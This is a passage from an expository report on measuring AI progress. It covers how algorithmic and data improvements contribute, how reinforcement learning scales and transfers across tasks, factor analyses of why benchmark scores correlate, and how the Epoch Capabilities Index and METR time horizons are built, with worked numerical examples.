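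One explanation is that some improvements are worth much more at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements, including the switch to transformers from the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. At small scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. But the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

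Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla balance between parameters and data by another 3.7, and all the other improvements by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale. A developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 from the same decade of improvements.

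If they are right, progress can't be cleanly divided into compute and algorithms. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with all the returns to scale, including those that an LSTM would never have produced. However, Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold for another five orders of magnitude of compute.

Better data is the other explanation, which Millidge defended in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured this on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They warn that small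 models benefit most from carefully filtered text, and that many design changes mainly helped by preventing very large training runs from failing, which an experiment of this size can't detect.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. The model receives a problem and writes, for example, 16 solutions. A program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The training software then subtracts the average reward from each solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in solutions with positive scores more probable and those in solutions with negative scores less probable.

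If all 16 solutions fail, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and Millidge argues that it began to work well once better data had produced such models.

Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for it as for pretraining when it made R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI then increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 hours of processor time finding out what such increases achieve. They found that the share of solutions that are correct, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve in compute *C*:

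$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling, *A*. It has made half the possible gain when compute reaches *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* sets how steep the rise is. With *B* = 2, doubling compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again takes it to 94%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it predicted the second half closely. The ceiling for their best method was about 61%, but the ceiling changes with the training setup. With an otherwise standard method, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised final performance. The size of the pretrained model still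 matters, since a much larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

These forecasts were for unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. Over the first 200 steps, they were often nearly identical to a straight line in the logarithm of compute. After that, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that mixed in programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Early results are therefore weak evidence of where scores will level off.

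### Longer reasoning at answer time

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about 2 operations per parameter, so a model that answers immediately can do very little computation on a hard problem. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first. Because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, the model can build on partial results, correct mistakes and try other approaches. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations to write one token and about 5 × 10¹⁴ to write 32,000. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning can become so long that Khatri and colleagues insert a sentence beginning "Okay, time is up" to end it.

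On mathematics benchmarks, scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each gain of the same size requires multiplying the length by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new high on their capability scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The rate of progress on the scale had nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method dates the change to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, so either something else contributed or the date is imprecise. The method also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none.

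A second way to use more compute on a question is to have the model make many separate attempts at it. Cheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and BoxNet is a reasoning puzzle.

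| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | BoxNet, before | BoxNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 16 | 51.4% | 67.2% | 17.9% | 28.7% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 78.9% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve most of the AIME problems on some attempts. The training made it succeed far more often on the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it solved fewer problems than before. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and asked whether the method gives a model any new reasoning ability. On BoxNet, however, the trained model solved more problems at every number of attempts. This is consistent with a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

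The AIME reversal is weak evidence for either view. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so the difference is only two problems, 27 solved against 25. On AIME 2025 the trained model was ahead by two problems. Luck also affects these counts, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and in a thousand attempts a model can get some of them right without a valid solution.

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies a model used before and after training on 240 questions from six benchmarks, with 16 solutions per question from each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster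 search. The original model might also have produced that search with a few hundred more attempts, so the experiment doesn't show that the strategy was new to it.

### Does training on mathematics improve other tasks?

If reinforcement learning improves general reasoning, a model trained on mathematics should also get better at tasks that have little to do with mathematics. Cheng and colleagues gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, then tested both on 18 benchmarks. These are some of the scores, in percent:

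| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

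Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and each got worse on the rest. The difference may be partly because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Qwen had only been pretrained. Qwen's largest gain, from 11.8 to 53.6 on questions about a conversation, probably came partly from learning to give answers in the expected form.

Cheng and colleagues explain such mixed results with a simplified account in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that work there more probable, and this preference spreads to other problems the model treats as similar. Suppose the model uses three strategies on a new task, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours the first two. In the extreme case, the third strategy's probability falls to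 0 and the other two rise proportionally, to 0.625 and 0.375. If only the second strategy works, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, although the model has learned nothing about the task. If only the third works, the rate drops from 20% to 0.

Imitation carries over less well than reinforcement learning. When the team trained Qwen to copy 40,000 solutions written by a larger model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Some of these scores fell to zero, which suggests that the models had stopped answering in a form the marking software could read. Two research groups, led by Chu and by Huan, had also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation.

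Training on mathematics seems to carry over to other subjects unusually well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained separate models on mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model in the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, this minimum improved on the base model. Mathematics helped the other subjects most and gained least from them, and training on database queries lowered the mathematics figure by 4.0 points. In *ROSS* (2026), further training a 35-billion-parameter model on its own mathematics solutions improved its results on every programming and instruction-following test the researchers ran. Training on programming left its mathematics scores about the same, with a loss of 1.8 points on one competition and gains of 1.6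 and 2.7 on two others.

Other experiments found that training in one area can lower performance in another. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training on mathematics alone raised performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but lowered it on programming by 3.23%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on other subjects hurt performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on a broad range of visual tasks helped with others, while narrow training could teach a default strategy that was wrong for other tasks. Skills from one multi-step game seldom helped with another.

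The gain may not come from the subject matter of the training problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score the answers. These models improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as models trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. This is easier to explain if training made the models use what pretraining had already taught them than if it taught them new mathematics. But models rewarded only for correct answers soon levelled off on open-ended tasks.

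Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the frontier ones and questions that a model answers in a single reply. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is closer to current practice. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 multi-step programming tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points, including two on which it ran inside unfamiliar software. They concluded that the model had learned little new subject knowledge but had become better at finishing the work. The largest gain, from 1 to 5 tasks out of 20, came on software projects lasting several hours, longer than anything in training. With only 20 tasks, luck could account for much of that gain. The study is good evidence that persistence carries over from short programming tasks to long ones, but much weaker evidence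 that it carries over to other kinds of work.

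## Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when they cover different subjects. Several research groups have studied this pattern with the methods psychologists use on human test scores. Most found that one number per model accounts for at least half of the variation in scores. A general ability would produce that result, but so would a set of unrelated abilities that all improve as developers release newer and larger models.

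### Summarising many tests with one number

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. Researchers first put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every test a variance of 1. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone could increase the variance.

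Suppose that three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then

$$\frac{1}{3}\,(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 \times 0.8) = 2.6$$

where the 6 appears because each of the three pairs of tests counts twice. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so this first component holds 2.6/3, or 87% of it. The other two components hold about 7% each.

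If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Three uncorrelated tests still give a share of 33%, while twelve give 8%, so a high share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

Factor analysis assumes that each score is a common factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a part that belongs to that test alone. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the method as separating shared variation from variation specific to each test. If two tests have only the factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Correlations of 0.8 therefore imply loadings of √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance. PCA gives 87% for the same data because its component also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

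Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which removes any relation between the tests, and repeat the PCA thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than 95% of the corresponding components from the shuffled data. This helps rule out chance, but it can't show what caused the correlations, so the dispute over Spearman's *g* also arises for AI models.

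### One factor or several

Two early studies came to opposite conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), which is hard to reconcile with a single ability. But the sample was small for that many tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, grouped most of the tasks the same way.

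In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) found only one factor, both on a public leaderboard of open models and on GLUE, an older collection of language tests. Ilić also drew two random sets of ten leaderboard tests, a hundred times. The models' factor scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average, so the choice among these tests made little difference.

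The leaderboard contained many near-copies of the same models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cut 3,862 entries to 591 and found a weaker general factor, at 66% instead of 85%. Less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results, so the lower figure probably comes from the different tests and method. They expected four narrower factors beneath the general factor, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but found only a single factor that combined knowledge and reading.

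They named their factor "artificial general ability" because they doubted that it measured intelligence. A high score might instead reflect achievement, meaning mastery of what a model has already been taught. Krakauer says they concluded that the factor was achievement, but they left the question open, partly because none of the tests they used measured reasoning about unfamiliar problems well.

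Later studies used other collections of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer used a core set of five.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
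| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić, leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance the tests share) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports that the first component explains only about half the variance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the same models and gives a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. By the formula above, if 15 tests all correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain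 about 75% of the variance, compared with about half in the first analysis. The two analyses covered different sets of benchmarks, and for the PCA Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

### Why the results differ

The choice of tests strongly affects how closely scores rise together. Nineteen of Ilić's 22 leaderboard tests were subjects from MMLU, with the same four-option format. Ilić also dropped every test on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, which is about what guessing gives. In Ilić's study with Gignac, the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test counted three times. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that measured text prediction directly, and those tasks formed a separate factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which covers a method for evaluating AI, also attributes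 the conflicting results partly to a lack of diversity in the tests.

Narrow tests don't seem to fully explain the high correlations, though. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for a wide range of human tests and 0.55 to 0.60 for the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test. Tests for models are also much longer than tests for people, which makes the scores more reliable and so raises correlations. But the six shortest tests, with no more than 52 questions each, still correlated at 0.63 on average.

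The same data can also be described with either one factor or three. Burnell and colleagues used rotation, which spreads the variance over several factors to make each easier to interpret. Their three factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could account for what they share. Parallel analysis of the leaderboard data indicated two factors, but Ilić kept only one because the two correlated at 0.80 and the second had no clear meaning.

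*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible arrangements of factors using individual answers from more than 4,000 models. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers most accurately, though only by a small margin. Treating the benchmarks as unrelated explained the correlations worst. A single score for each model therefore leaves out some real differences, but the usual practice of reporting each benchmark as if it measured something separate ignores what the benchmarks have in common.

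The first component's share of the variance also depends on whether researchers analyse whole benchmarks or single tasks. A single pass or fail is a noisy measurement, and averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels much of the noise, so whole benchmarks correlate with each other more strongly than individual tasks do. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed the individual tasks in two programming benchmarks. The first component explained 50.5% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench. Only the first two components were reproducible across different sets of models, so the meaning of the smaller ones depended on the set used.

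### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening since 2024. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on MMLU, two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. That share fell to 80% among seven models released over the next six months, and to 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise, after they had all relied on larger models and more data.

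The 64% figure is very weak evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle group, which removes any real relation between the tests, the first component still reached 64% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. This would happen more often with only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few for a statistical test. A comparison on five benchmarks is somewhat better because it has seven models in each group. In that comparison, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%.

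Even a real fall does not necessarily mean that models have specialised, because correlations also weaken when models become more alike. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the test. If the standard deviation is 15 for general ability and 5 for each specific skill, two tests correlate at 225/250, or 0.9. If the standard deviation of general ability shrinks to 5, the correlation drops to 25/50, or 0.5, though the tests depend on general ability exactly as before. Something like this happens as benchmarks saturate, and the average score in Krakauer's two groups of seven rose from 59% to 80%. More recent models still show a strong general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), an analysis of frontier models, found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance and that no other component passed parallel analysis.

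Krakauer also reports trade-offs beneath the general factor, but the evidence is a set of negative correlations of a kind that removing the first component creates by itself. After that component was removed from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. In the example with three tests, removing it leaves every pair correlated at −0.5, although no skill there comes at the expense of another. With five equally correlated tests, every pair is left at −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's average.

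The two pairs that stayed clearly positive were competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests that harder reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills, though the data come from only 19 models.

### Pooling models from different years

Most of these studies pool models released years apart, which can produce a general factor even when the abilities tested are unrelated. For example, developers might work on two unrelated abilities, with the average score on each rising from 20 in the first year to 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Within any one year, the scores have a standard deviation of 5, and a model's score on one ability does not predict its score on the other.

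If each year has the same number of models, the variance between years is

$$\frac{(20-50)^2 + (50-50)^2 + (80-50)^2}{3} = 600$$

The variance within a year is 5², or 25. Only the part between years is common to both abilities, so when someone pools the three years the correlation is

$$\frac{600}{600 + 25} = 0.96$$

PCA would then find a first component holding 98% of the variance, even though the correlation within each year is zero.

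Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer measured the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Release date therefore explains some of the pattern in this sample, but not most of it. The correction may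 also remove too much, because if later models have more general ability, some of the trend reflects that ability.

### Size, shared data and related models

Models released in the same month still differ in size. To account for size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the number of parameters for each of the 19 BIG-bench tasks, then correlated the variation in scores that the curves didn't explain. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

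That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average between human tests, and size explained only about 47% of the variation in Kearns's main factor. Kearns also removed only the effect of parameter count, not of training compute, so some of what remained may still come from scale. Scale and general ability could also both explain the correlations. If more compute raises one ability that all the tasks depend on, the general factor will rise with size.

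Kearns also argues that the dominant factor disappears in a statistical model that lets size influence abilities directly. In that model, the factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But Kearns had also converted the scores to a different scale, and on that scale the factor split almost the same way, into 41% and 37%, even when the model left size out. The conversion therefore seems to have caused the split, although a similar conversion in *One Capability or Many?* made the first component larger.

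Related models on a leaderboard make the results look more certain than they are, a problem that Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 versions of one weak model and 100 of one strong model. Almost any two tests will correlate nearly perfectly, and the result will look certain because there are 200 entries. But there are only two independent models, and a straight line passes through any two points. Ilić and Gignac removed entries with similar scores or similar names, but models with different names can still share a base model.

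Models from different developers aren't fully independent either, because they learn from much of the same web text. If that text contains a lot of physics and history, a model that absorbs it better will improve at both, even if the two subjects require different knowledge. Developers also work on many benchmarks at once, whereas nobody designs pupils to do better on every part of an exam. Google, for example, published results on nineteen benchmarks when it released Gemini 3.

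### A deep ability or many purchased ones

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that developers must improve separately. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on every ability.

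If each skill depends on its own training data, even models released on the same day can have correlated scores. A company with a large budget can buy good data for mathematics, programming and medicine, while a company with a small budget can afford little in any of these fields. A general factor calculated from the scores would then partly measure how much each company spent.

AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. When language models began to improve rapidly, training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks at once.

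The second component in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. It had positive weights on tests of operating a computer, doing office work and running a simulated factory, and negative weights on tests of understanding video, a visual test and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks where a model acts by itself, and this did not make its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

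Epoch AI regards this as only slight evidence, because the component was barely larger than chance would produce. The negative weights are also less informative than they appear, because when every weight in a first component is positive, the second must have weights of both signs. A high score on the second component therefore means that a model was weaker at mathematics than its general level would predict, but it may still be good at mathematics. The five Claude models may also resemble one another simply because they share training data and methods. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales instead of one to pursue the idea that benchmark scores have more than one dimension.

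Developers' spending on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, may be better evidence for the contingent world, because it suggests that they don't expect general improvement to be enough. But they might also buy this material because training on it carries over to other work.

### What could tell them apart

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, then checking whether it follows the general component. In the deep world, models with high general scores should also do well on it, while in the contingent world the two scores should be close to unrelated. The test would work best on models of similar age, because differences in release date could otherwise create the correlation. It is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Benchmarks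 on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the famous ones are a biased sample.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They adapted three psychological tests in which models complete patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens and work out a sorting rule that keeps changing. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the models had a deep ability. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Many of the models had trouble reading images, so the low correlation may be evidence that vision is a separate skill, and only weak evidence about whether reasoning is general. Ten models is also a small sample, and all three tests are old and well known.

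In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The rankings on different benchmarks then agreed more closely. This suggests that some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from what developers prepared their models for, and that the models also differ in a more general capacity to benefit from training. The result supports the idea of an underlying ability, though that ability may be closer to learning speed than to breadth.

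The most direct evidence would come from scaling models while making no effort to improve one particular skill. If that skill improved as fast as the others, the result would strongly support the deep explanation, and if it didn't improve at all, the contingent one. The transfer experiments, mostly on small models, come closest to this test, and their mixed results suggest that both explanations are partly right. The question is harder to settle for the largest models because developers seldom disclose which skills they have neglected.

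## How many benchmarks are combined into one score

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average each model's scores, but this is fair only if every model is tested on the same benchmarks. Researchers usually run new models on hard benchmarks and seldom on old ones, so a strong model can have a low average because its benchmarks were harder. Averaging also understates the differences between leading models when some benchmarks are saturated. If all the leading models score 98% or 99% on half of the benchmarks, that half adds almost the same amount to every average and dilutes the differences on the other half. The most widely used alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

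### The method, with an example

Ho and colleagues set out the method in their "Rosetta Stone" paper. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. An S-shaped curve links them to the score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95% on one with a slope of 3. A steep slope means the tasks are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. Near 0% and 100% the curve is almost flat, so models of very different capability get nearly the same score. A saturated benchmark therefore has little influence on how the leading models compare.

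The fitting software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with fewer than four scores.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the method handles the gaps. Models A and C have no test in common, but model B took both tests. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

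| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken | 73% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 50% | 3 |

A scored 73% on the easy test, so its capability is one unit above that test's difficulty. B scored 88%, which puts it two units above. B scored 27% on the hard test, so it is one unit below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 3. C scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. That makes C two units more capable than A, although plain averages rank the three models in the opposite order. The formula also predicts that A should get 12% on the hard test and C should get 95% on the easy one, which are the two missing scores.

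The comparison depends entirely on B and the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its estimated difficulty from the same scores would be 2.5, and C's lead over A would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. With real data, the software also has to estimate the slopes, which requires many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

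### What ten points mean

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

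A ten-point gain is half the distance between those two models. In theory it represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. The same gain can raise a model's score a great deal on a steep benchmark whose difficulty is near the model's level, and almost not at all on a saturated one. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI found that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models has averaged about eight points since January 2026, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

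On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better, because the uncertainty in a score can be larger than that. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores can also shift slightly without a model being retested, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in.

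Newer versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The index places models relative to one another and to benchmarks, but no score on it marks the point at which a model can do a job.

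### Predicting results outside the index

If the index captures something broad, it should predict results that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues tried this with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. Of the single benchmarks with enough data to try the same thing, the median explained 62%. Their formula is

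$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, the formula predicts 3.8 minutes, and METR measured about 4. For GPT-5, it predicts about 3 hours, and METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. The formula therefore works over a wide range, but an error of a third is large when comparing two similar models. METR's tasks are mostly programming, which many of the benchmarks in the index also test, so the match is better evidence about software than about very different kinds of work.

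For benchmarks in the index that had more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Its errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Other statistical models also try to separate an AI model's capabilities from its scores. Psychologists' factor models allow for measurement error but ignore the AI model's size. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed a method that compresses benchmark scores into a few components and uses scaling laws to predict other scores from them, but it treats every score as exact. Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some random error. This model predicted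 results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method. That is good evidence for the approach, because a model that only fitted the quirks of its data would predict new benchmarks badly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, a unit people can understand without knowing any benchmark. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays experts to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that each task typically has about four attempts, and that for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate instead.

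Each AI model then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve for the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

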